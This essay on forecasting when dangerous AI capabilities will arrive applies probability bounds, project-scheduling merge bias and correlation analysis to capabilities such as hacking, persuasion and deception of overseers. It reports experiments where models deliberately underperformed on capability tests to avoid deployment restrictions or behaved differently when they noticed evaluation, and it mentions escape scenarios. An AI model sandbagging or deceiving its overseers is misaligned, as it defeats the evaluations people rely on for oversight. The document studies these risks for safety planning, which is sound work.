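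To forecast a date, each expert would have to give the probability that a capability crosses its threshold by the end of each of several years. Suppose three experts put the chance for 2028 at 75%, 45% and 10%. The average, 43%, keeps some of their disagreement in the forecast. Averaging their best-guess dates is worse. If those are mid-2027, early 2029 and early 2034, the average is early 2030, which none of them named.

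Experts can consider evidence that no test captures, such as a developer's plan to train models for persuasion. But they read the same few studies, so agreement among three experts may be little more informative than one expert's opinion. They may also interpret a question differently. If asked "When will AI be able to deceive its overseers?", each may imagine a different overseer. Asking when AI will reach a specified score on a specified test would reduce this ambiguity, though it would cover less.

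### When a score understates the ability

All three methods start from test results, which can miss abilities a model has, usually because the testers did not get the best out of it (weak elicitation). AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could understate another's awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. AISI says it may underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities in general, partly because it often cannot retrain the models it tests.

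Underestimating a model by 10 points shifts the forecast date more when its score is higher. At the 30-month rate above, a model that scores 60% but could manage 70% is four months further along than it looks. A model that scores 85% but could manage 95% is 11 months further along, and has already reached the target.

Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct. Bengio and colleagues cite some experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. AISI confirmed that models, including open models several generations behind the best, can underperform subtly when instructed to. It has not caught a model doing so unprompted. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of AISI's past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed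 they were being evaluated and acted differently.

That is evidence, but only about what models write down. Li and colleagues found that models without written reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as though they are unaware of it. Underperforming on purpose also takes situational awareness and deception, two of the abilities whose arrival forecasters have most trouble predicting. If those arrive first, scores for everything else become less trustworthy, because a flat score could mean either that a model has stopped improving or that it has started holding back. A capability that seems to lag behind the others may then already be past its threshold.

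Tests can also overstate a capability. RepliBench's tasks are easier than the real actions, and Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked, provided the models answer honestly. A score is a lower bound on performance in that test, but it is weaker evidence of performance outside it.

### Leave the capability out, or assume it arrives with the others?

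Suppose that in the earlier worked example, where A, B and C cross at 13.3, 25.3 and 31.7 months, nobody can measure C. A forecaster who leaves C out gets about 25 months, which is roughly six months too early if the harm needs C. Assuming that C arrives along with the others gives the same forecast, because the latest date is still B's. The forecast changes only if the forecaster allows for C arriving after B.

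There is a decent case for leaving the forecast at 25 months. If the thresholds for A and B are right, models won't have all the required capabilities before then, so people preparing safeguards can use it as the earliest date for that pathway. Preparing six months early usually does less harm than being late. Persuasion and awareness of being tested both tend to rise with model size, which gives some support to the idea that unmeasured abilities keep pace with measured ones. Models may also already have C, and a weak test may have missed it.

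However, the capabilities without trends are more likely to lag than the measured ones. Researchers lack trends for them because success is hard to score, and Toner argued that abilities without a clear signal of success are also hard to train. Leaving out deception and judgement gives a date that mostly reflects progress in software and hacking. If that date passes without incident, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary, when the forecast had merely omitted the slowest capabilities.

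The second argument seems stronger the more a capability involves an opponent or slow feedback. The evidence already supports treating modest thresholds as crossed for awareness of testing and for persuasion in short text conversations, so leaving these out does little harm. Self-replication has a rough date with wide uncertainty. Deception of competent overseers and long-range judgement have no comparable evidence to base a date on. A forecaster who thinks a pathway needs them should give each a spread of dates that includes "already" and "not for many years", even though the numbers will be mostly opinion.

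## Combining several uncertain dates into one probability

The maximum rule turns known crossing dates into one joint crossing date. In practice each crossing date is uncertain, so a joint forecast gives the probability that all the required capabilities will be present by any given date.

The joint crossing date is the latest of the separate ones, so it falls on or before a date t only if every capability has crossed by t:

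P(T ≤ t) = P(T1 ≤ t and T2 ≤ t and … and Tn ≤ t)

If the crossing dates are independent, so that learning one would tell a forecaster nothing about the others, the probability on the right is a product:

P(T ≤ t) = P(T1 ≤ t) × P(T2 ≤ t) × … × P(Tn ≤ t)

In *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, a companion to their scheduling textbook, Baker and Trietsch (2019) use the same rule for the time at which several parallel jobs have all finished.

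Suppose each of three capabilities has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold by the end of 2029. If they are independent, the chance that all three will have crossed by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

### How far the median moves

The median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. In the example, each of the three capabilities has its median at the end of 2029, but the product of their probabilities is only 12.5% at that point. The joint median comes later, when each probability reaches 79.4%, since 0.794 cubed is about 0.5.

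If the three dates follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same median and spread, each reaches 79.4% at 0.82 standard deviations after its median. The same calculation works for other numbers of capabilities:

| Capabilities in the set | Probability each must reach | Shift of the median, in standard deviations | Shift if the standard deviation is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 0.55 | 7 months |
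| 3 | 79% | 0.82 | 10 months |
| 4 | 84% | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 8 | 92% | 1.39 | 17 months |

Each additional capability delays the joint median by less than the one before. The delay is also proportional to the spread of the probability distributions for the individual dates, so two forecasters who agree on every individual median can still disagree by a year about the joint median if one of them is much less certain.

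The shift is smaller when one capability is clearly the slowest. In the earlier worked example, A, B and C crossed at 13.3, 25.3 and 31.7 months. Now treat those dates as medians of independent normal distributions, each with an invented standard deviation of eight months:

| Months from now | A has crossed | B has crossed | C has crossed | All three have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 91% | 44% | 17% | 7% |
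| 32 | 99% | 80% | 51% | 41% |
| 36 | Over 99% | 91% | 70% | 64% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 97% | 85% | 82% |

The joint median is about month 34, only two months after C's. If all three had the same median, the shift would be more than six months. When the dates were certain, B did not affect the joint crossing date because it crossed six months before C. With uncertain dates, B crosses after C in about 29% of cases, so it accounts for most of the two-month shift.

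### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

Crossing dates for AI capabilities are probably not independent, since the same computing power and the same research feed all of them. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about how the dates depend on one another can bound the joint probability. The bounds take their name from the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding. If p1 to pn are the separate probabilities of having crossed by some date, then

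max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all have crossed) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

The upper bound holds because the whole set cannot be more likely to be present than its least likely member. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) proves the lower bound using the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. If three capabilities each have an 80% chance of being present, each has a 20% chance of being missing. The chance that at least one is missing is then at most 60%, so the chance that all three are present is at least 40%.

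Both the lower bound of 40% and the upper bound of 80% are possible. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. If A is missing in two of them, B in two others and C in two more, all three are present in four, or 40%. If all three are missing in the same two futures, they are all present in eight, or 80%. If they are independent, the probability is 51%. Improving on the lower bound requires some information about the dependence. *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (2016) notes that this bound is the best possible at each point, for any number of variables.

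| Each of three capabilities has crossed with probability | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |

Dependence between the capabilities matters most for early dates. When each of three capabilities has a 95% chance of being present, the chance that all three are present is between 85% and 95%, however they depend on each other. When each has a 10% chance, the joint probability is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if they always arrive together. Someone worried about danger arriving early should therefore be suspicious of a small joint probability found by multiplying the individual ones.

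The bounds also limit the joint median. It can't be earlier than the latest of the separate medians, because before that date at least one capability has less than a 50% chance of having crossed. For three normal dates with the same median and spread, it can't be more than 0.97 standard deviations later, because by then each capability has an 83.3% chance of having crossed, which brings the lower bound on the joint probability to 50%. If the dates are independent, the joint median is 0.82 standard deviations later, close to that limit. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence is therefore much more likely to put the joint median too late than too early.

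Risk analysts in other fields also have incomplete information about how uncertain quantities depend on each other. A report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, reviews ways to calculate bounds in such cases. It also covers what it describes as pervasive and dangerous myths that risk analysts hold about dependence.

### Merge bias in project scheduling

Project planners ran into this problem in the 1950s. In large projects, several strands of work must often all finish before the next step can begin, so the slowest strand sets the date. Planners call the resulting delay merge bias.

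In *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%. A third test with the same chance lowers that to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery was already five days behind schedule and had 57 tasks leading into it. The programme office had not analysed the schedule risk. If those 57 tasks were independent, each would have needed a 98.8% chance of being on time for the delivery to have an even chance of being on time.

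*Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) describes the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), the standard planning method of the time, which the US Navy used to manage the development of the Polaris missile. Planners estimate an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each activity and combine them into an average. They then add up the averages along each chain of activities and take the longest total as the length of the project. This ignores the chance that another chain takes longer.

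*M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) reports that the earlier paper briefly admitted its estimated times were "always too small". Ballesteros-Pérez explains why with dice. One die averages 3.5. If two activities each take as many days as a die shows and both have to finish, the wait is set by the higher die, which averages about 4.5 days. With 10 dice, the chance that at least one shows a six is 84%. The highest value also varies less as more dice are added, so the finish is later but less variable.

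One of the PERT authors soon published a correction. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the greater of two normal variables. If two independent dates have means m1 and m2 and standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the mean of the later one is

m1 × Φ(a) + m2 × Φ(−a) + s × φ(a), where s = √(σ1² + σ2²) and a = (m1 − m2) / s

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and φ(a) is the height of its bell curve at a. For C and B above, s is 11.3 and a is 0.57, and the mean of the later date is 33.7 months, two months after C's mean. The exact calculation is cumbersome for more than two variables, so Clark approximated it by repeating the two-variable step, combining the result with one new variable at a time.

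Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, offered an estimate of expected project length that is never worse than PERT's and usually much better. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, proves that the expected project length is never less than that of the longest chain in PERT's calculation, and that the two are equal only if one chain is certain to be the longest. The expected length can't be less because the project takes at least as long as PERT's chain in every possible outcome. The gap can be very large. In Möhring's example, several parallel jobs each take between zero and two days, with every duration equally likely. PERT's estimate is one day however many jobs there are, but with eight jobs the chance of finishing within a day is about 0.4%.

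How much this matters in practice depends on the shape of the project. Ballesteros-Pérez summarises MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964) as finding that PERT is too optimistic unless one chain is clearly longer than the rest. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real case in which a manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. According to that paper, the bias is large when parallel paths have similar average durations and large variances.

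A forecaster who takes the median date for each AI capability and reports the latest one is using PERT's shortcut, and likewise tends to forecast the danger too early. Correcting for this can push the forecast too late if the dates are positively correlated but treated as independent. Baker and Trietsch write that most of this literature assumed activities were independent, although Clark's formulas can handle correlation.

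GAO recommends simulation, which also works for AI forecasts. A computer draws a random crossing date for each capability from its distribution, takes the latest one, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the latest date falls before the end of 2029 is the joint probability that all the capabilities have arrived by then. If the harm has several pathways, the program takes the latest date within each pathway and then the earliest of those. The dates don't have to follow normal distributions, and the draws can include dependence between them.

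### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some writers on AI risk distrust this kind of multiplication. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying them, and concluding that the event is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles for Trump and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which comes to a little under 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 prediction markets put his chances at 75%, which implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. People who have read about overconfidence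 would hesitate to write down numbers that high, but Yudkowsky argues that anyone who refuses to "can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero".

One surprising nomination does not show that the 2% forecast was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the arithmetic behind the complaint is sound. If a forecaster calls every step "likely" and gives each one 80%, the same harm gets a probability of 11% when divided into ten steps and about 1% when divided into 20.

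Lists of required capabilities can make the combined probability too low. If each of the eight properties listed by Uuk and colleagues were 80% likely, multiplying the probabilities would give 17%. That low figure depends on all eight being necessary, which is doubtful.

Three separate errors can produce a number that is too low:

- The forecaster multiplies the wrong probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post responding to Yudkowsky, quotes this as his first and foremost point. The chance of each later step has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was instead using his original view of Trump throughout.
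- The forecaster treats a step as required when there is a way around it.
- The forecaster avoids probabilities near 100%, even for steps that are almost certain.

Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication is correct, because the probability that A, B and C all happen always equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). They say the fallacy is in the inputs, so those should be fixed and the formula kept. Splitting an event up also protects against the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. A vivid account of an AI system that hacks its way out, recruits an employee and hides for months can feel probable just because it is coherent.

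Another reply is that the opposite error exists. The effective altruism community post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing many alternative routes to an event can inflate the estimate of its probability, just as listing many conditions can shrink it. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 5% chance when the true chance is 1%, the combined probability comes to about 40% instead of about 10%. A forecast that lists several conditions and several routes, as the OR of ANDs does, can contain both errors.

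It is unclear how often forecasts made by multiplying probabilities are too low, because the debate relies on a few memorable examples rather than a record of many forecasts.

### Conditional probabilities, pathways and a direct estimate

The most important repair is to ask conditional questions. Take five capabilities, each with a 70% chance of having crossed by the end of 2030. Multiplying gives 17%. Now suppose the forecaster goes through them in order and asks each time, "If all the previous ones have crossed by then, how likely is this one?" A world in which AI agents already do months of work unaided is probably one in which AI progressed quickly, so the answers should rise:

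| Capability | Taken separately | Given all the earlier ones | Running total from the conditional figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cyber skill | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| Situational awareness | 70% | 90% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 70% | 92% | 49% |
| Deception of overseers | 70% | 95% | 47% |

The figures are invented, but the gap between 17% and 47% is typical for five moderately dependent conditions. The order of the conditions does not affect the true answer, so a forecaster can choose the order that makes the questions easiest to answer.

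Estimates of conditional probabilities can also be too high, and the upper bound can show when they are. If AI has an 80% chance of being capable of long autonomous work by some date and a 40% chance of being able to deceive its overseers, then the probability of deception given autonomous work can't be above 50%. Otherwise, the chance of having both capabilities would exceed the 40% chance of deception.

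The next repair is to list the alternative pathways without counting shared capabilities twice. In the earlier example, both the hacking and the persuasion pathways need long autonomous work. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of being capable of that by some date. If it is, suppose the rest of the hacking pathway has a 30% chance of being in place and the rest of the persuasion pathway 40%. The hacking pathway then has an 18% chance of being open and the persuasion pathway 24%. If the remaining parts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one pathway is open is 35%. Treating the two whole pathways as independent gives 38%, because it counts the arrival of autonomous work as two separate events, one for each pathway. If nobody knows how the remaining parts depend on each other, the probability is between 24% and 42%.

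A forecaster may also doubt whether the harm requires a particular capability. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of having all the other capabilities and a 15% chance of having those and also being able to deceive overseers. If the forecaster is 70% confident that the harm requires deception, the combined probability is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 40%, or 22.5%. Stating the doubt explicitly is better than keeping deception in the set and raising its probability without saying so.

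Finally, the forecaster can estimate the joint probability directly, before multiplying, and compare that estimate with the product. If the direct estimate is 40% and the product is 17%, at least one of them is wrong. The direct estimate may lean too much on METR's software trend. The product may treat linked capabilities as independent or include one that the harm doesn't need. A product of 17% implies an 83% chance that at least one of the five capabilities will not have crossed its threshold by the end of 2030. A forecaster who believes that should be able to name the capabilities most likely to be missing and explain what would hold them back after the others had arrived.

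## What correlated trends do to the forecast

Multiplying separate probabilities treats the crossing dates as independent (a correlation of 0), while reporting the latest median treats them as always early or late together (a correlation of 1). The right assumption is probably somewhere in between.

### What moves the dates together, and what moves them apart

Computing power is the most obvious factor that makes capabilities advance together. If a chip shortage delays the next generation of models by six months, it delays whatever that generation would have gained in hacking, persuasion and planning. A better training method brings those gains forward. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's trend, notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became about twice as fast in early 2024, when the growth of METR's horizons sped up by a similar factor. In April 2026 Epoch AI, the research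 group behind the index, found that three of four measures had sped up, namely the index, METR's 50% horizon and a score made from mathematics benchmarks. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The three results are not fully independent, because the index also includes mathematics benchmarks.

AI help with research could become the strongest shared influence on these trends, because it speeds up the work behind every capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

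Forecast errors can also be correlated even when the capabilities are unrelated. If researchers in every domain overestimate how long tasks take people by a factor of two, every time horizon is twice as long as it should be, and every date forecast from one is a doubling time too early. A joint forecast reflects the forecaster's uncertainty, so a possible shared measurement error raises the correlation between the dates, just as a shared cause does.

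Other influences make the capabilities reach dangerous levels at different times. Developers focus training on particular domains, above all coding, and on skills that a program can score. Safeguards also act on one capability at a time. Better monitoring, for example, makes hiding harder but has no effect on hacking.

One way to model the correlation is to add two shifts to each capability's typical crossing date, one shared by all the capabilities and one specific to that capability. The correlation is then the shared shift's fraction of the variance. If each date has a standard deviation of 12 months and the correlation is 0.5, each shift has a standard deviation of about 8.5 months.

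### The later of two dates

Take two capabilities whose crossing dates are normally distributed with the same mean m, the same standard deviation s and correlation r. The expected joint crossing date is

m + s × √((1 − r) / π)

and its variance is

s² × (1 − (1 − r) / π)

Both formulas follow from the fact that the later of two dates equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has mean m whatever the correlation. The difference between the dates is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s × √(2(1 − r)), and the mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The mean gap is therefore 2s × √((1 − r)/π), and half of that is the delay in the formula.

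The variance is the sum of s² × (1 + r)/2 from the average of the two dates and s² × (1 − r)/2 × (1 − 2/π) from half the gap between them. These add because the average and the gap are independent when both dates have the same spread.

With a standard deviation of 12 months, the results are:

| Correlation | Expected joint date, after the separate mean | Standard deviation of the joint date | Mean gap between first and last crossing | Chance that the gap is under three months |
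|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 months | 9.9 months | 13.5 months | 14% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 months | 11.0 months | 9.6 months | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 months | 11.8 months | 4.3 months | 42% |

A higher correlation makes the joint date earlier on average but less certain. If the dates are independent, the joint date is early only when both are early, so it is usually late but fairly predictable. If they move together, a single breakthrough or setback can shift both. At a correlation of 1, the two dates are effectively one, with the full 12-month spread of a single date.

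The correlation can also be negative, because a developer with a fixed supply of computing power who puts more of it into coding has less for everything else. At a correlation of −0.5, the expected joint date is 8.3 months after the separate mean, and the mean gap is 16.6 months.

With more than two capabilities, the delay is still proportional to √(1 − r) if every pair has the same correlation r. For three capabilities, the delay is 10.2 months when r is 0, 7.2 months when r is 0.5 and 3.2 months when r is 0.9.

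These are modest changes in an average. The probability of an early arrival changes much more:

| Time | Each has crossed | Both have crossed, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the mean | 16% | 2.5% | 6% | 12% |
| At the mean | 50% | 25% | 33% | 43% |
| 12 months after the mean | 84% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 makes the early probability nearly five times as large but adds only nine percentage points to the late one. The correlation therefore matters more to someone planning safeguards for the early case than to someone who only wants a central date.

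### Warning time

Warning time is the gap between the first crossing and the last, when people can see that some of the capabilities have arrived and can still prepare for the rest. In the table, it averages more than a year if the dates are independent and about four months if their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, there is also a 42% chance that it lasts less than three months.

High correlation has one advantage, which is that forecasters learn more from an early crossing about when the other capability will arrive. People would have less time to prepare, but stronger evidence that they should hurry. Suppose one capability crosses its threshold 12 months before its expected date and nobody has yet tested the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the other's expected date moves 10.8 months earlier and its standard deviation falls from 12 months to about five. At 0.5, the date moves six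 months earlier and the standard deviation is still more than 10 months. At 0, the forecaster learns nothing about the other capability.

Outsiders can use the warning only once they hear about the first crossing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. The first finished in July, so the public was at least three months behind it. A delay that long would use up most of a four-month warning.

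### When one capability lags far behind

The formulas above assume that both capabilities have the same expected date. If they don't, Clark's formula for the later of two dates still works, with the combined spread changed from √(σ1² + σ2²) to √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) to account for the correlation r. The table shows how many months the expected joint date falls after the slower capability's expected date, again with standard deviations of 12 months.

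| Difference between the expected dates | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 1.0 | under 0.1 |
| 24 months | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

If one capability is two years behind the other, changing the assumed correlation moves the expected joint date by less than three weeks. The slower capability will almost certainly reach its threshold last, so the joint date is the date it does so.

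In this case the warning time is long, about two years, whatever the correlation. But if the slower capability's expected date rests on weak tests, the two capabilities could arrive much closer together than forecast, which would shorten the warning.

### Correlation among the earliest dates

A single correlation describes how two dates move together on average, and it can be badly misleading about the extremes. For normal distributions, the link weakens towards the extremes. At a correlation of 0.5, if one capability's date is among its earliest 5%, the other's has only a 24% chance of being among its own earliest 5%, and that chance keeps shrinking as the cutoff becomes more extreme.

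Surprises in AI's progress at hacking and at persuasion may be mostly unrelated in ordinary years, but if AI starts to speed up its own development, all its capabilities could arrive early and together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a take-off, in which two capabilities both cross their thresholds in month 10. Otherwise their dates are independent, each with a mean of 36 months and a standard deviation of 12.

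Each capability then has a 12% chance of crossing its threshold within a year, and the overall correlation between the dates is only about 0.32. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1.5% chance that both cross within a year. A normal model with a correlation of 0.32 gives 3%. The correct probability is 10%, because nearly all the futures in which a given capability crosses within a year are take-offs, and in a take-off both capabilities cross.

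A forecaster who takes such an event seriously should therefore give it its own scenario and probability instead of raising the correlation to account for it. The same applies to events that would delay all the capabilities, such as an industry-wide slowdown like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026.

### Evidence for a common factor

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines several dozen AI benchmarks into one number because their scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI explains that each benchmark has its own logistic curve, which converts an index value into an expected score. If the single number works well, a model's real scores should fall close to these curves, and they mostly do.

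Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures how much of the variation between models a single dimension can explain. It uses principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation. This leading component captured about half the variance. Among the benchmarks that made up most of it, the weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest mathematics.

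The next component was much weaker and only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as using a computer, and negative weight to benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the post's title. The post interprets this as a sign that models become good at what their developers focus on, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

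Either of two causes would produce the same common factor. In what the post calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them.

The difference is crucial for loss of control. In a deep world, deception of overseers would improve along with coding even if nobody wanted it to. In a contingent world, it would improve only if training rewarded it. Developers have little reason to reward it on purpose, so it could lag behind other capabilities. The post treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world and heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though that spending might also produce skills that transfer widely.

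Most models have no score on most benchmarks, so Epoch filled in the missing scores from similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than it is. The *ADELE technical blog*, on a method for evaluating AI, cites two 2023 analyses of language models' abilities, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too little of what intelligence includes. None of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch's main component tests deception or persuasion.

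In a separate comparison, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. However, another passage on the same page swaps the last two figures.

Putting the 0.73 correlation into the formulas for crossing dates would be a mistake. Epoch warns that benchmarks with models from many years will correlate more strongly, since a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything. Suppose two abilities both rise by 10 points a year, and each model departs from the two trends by separate random amounts with a standard deviation of four points. Although these departures are independent, the abilities correlate at 0.82 for models spread evenly over three years and at about 0.12 for models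 released within the same six months.

The forecast depends on the correlation between surprises, such as how far ahead of its trend persuasion will be if hacking runs ahead of its own. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation. For hacking and software engineering, which share training methods and have similar doubling times, 0.7 to 0.9 is a reasonable guess. For software and the deception of overseers, 0.2 to 0.6 seems more sensible, and that range is wide mainly because it is unclear which of Epoch's two worlds is the real one. If two capabilities have the same expected date and standard deviations of 12 months, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 only moves the expected date of having both from 6.1 to 4.3 months after that shared date.

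### A rule that assumes the correlation is nearly perfect

Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons using the rule of thumb behind Naam's comparison, that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index. If the index rises by 15 points a year, that horizon doubles every four months.

The rule is convenient because a new model usually gets an index score before it gets a horizon. However, it doesn't allow for a model that is unusually good at mathematics but ordinary at long software projects, so it works only as long as the two abilities move almost perfectly together. The models in METR's sample fitted it well, though that is again mostly a comparison of older models with newer ones. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40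 hours, far above what Naam finds in real work at OpenAI and Google.

The units of the index are also partly a matter of choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Stretching part of the scale would keep the AI models in the same order but change how fast progress appears to be. Any claim that progress on the index has doubled in speed therefore depends on the statistical model used to set the scale.

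### Has AI sped up its own development?

The largest outside study of the common pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's records on training, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's staff did not try those models themselves.

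Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

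That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

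Whether to use 1.9 or 1.4 depends on what the forecast is for. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, as Naam argues from the public record, its speed should fall back once it has caught up, and 1.4 is the better guide to the industry. If it now leads and can keep up the pace, its own rate determines when the first dangerous model appears. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, after which the earlier trend continues, but the unreleased models make that view hard to defend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

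METR also warned that the index concentrates on tasks with easily checked results, so it may overstate improvement elsewhere. METR was uncertain how far the speed-up extends to broader, less well-specified work. The comparison may also overstate recent progress, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, METR noted signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects.

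Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### Why the pace increased

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because the polls took almost no thought to answer and individual productivity gains can differ from the company's overall speedup. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote, in a post that appears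 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how both could be partly right. Research needs people or AI systems to think of experiments, and computing power to run them. This is a different use of computing power from the training runs that METR ruled out. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and the extra progress then comes from both. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

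software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, whereas doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.46, which is 46% of the increase. But the two inputs multiply each other, so the share depends on which is counted first, and no single division is correct. If computing power is counted first, it multiplies the rate by 1.37, and labour supplies the remaining 63% of the increase.

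The cause of the speed-up affects crossing dates because it affects how long the speed-up will last. If the cause is AI assistance, better models should make research still faster, and all the capabilities could arrive earlier together, as in the take-off example. If the cause is spending, progress should slow when spending stops accelerating. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months but was not confident in that finding, having changed its mind several times during the study.

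### If the speed-up is general, and if it covers only checkable tasks

Suppose a pathway needs hacking, where success is easy to check, and deceiving overseers, where it isn't. At the old pace, hacking would cross its threshold in 16 months and deception in 24. These times are invented, and the multipliers are METR's central estimate and the two ends of its range.

| Pace compared with before | General speed-up: hacking | Deception, and so the joint date | Warning time | Checkable tasks only: hacking | Deception, and so the joint date | Warning time |
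|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12.3 months | 18.5 months | 6.2 months | 12.3 months | 24 months | 11.7 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months | 16 months |
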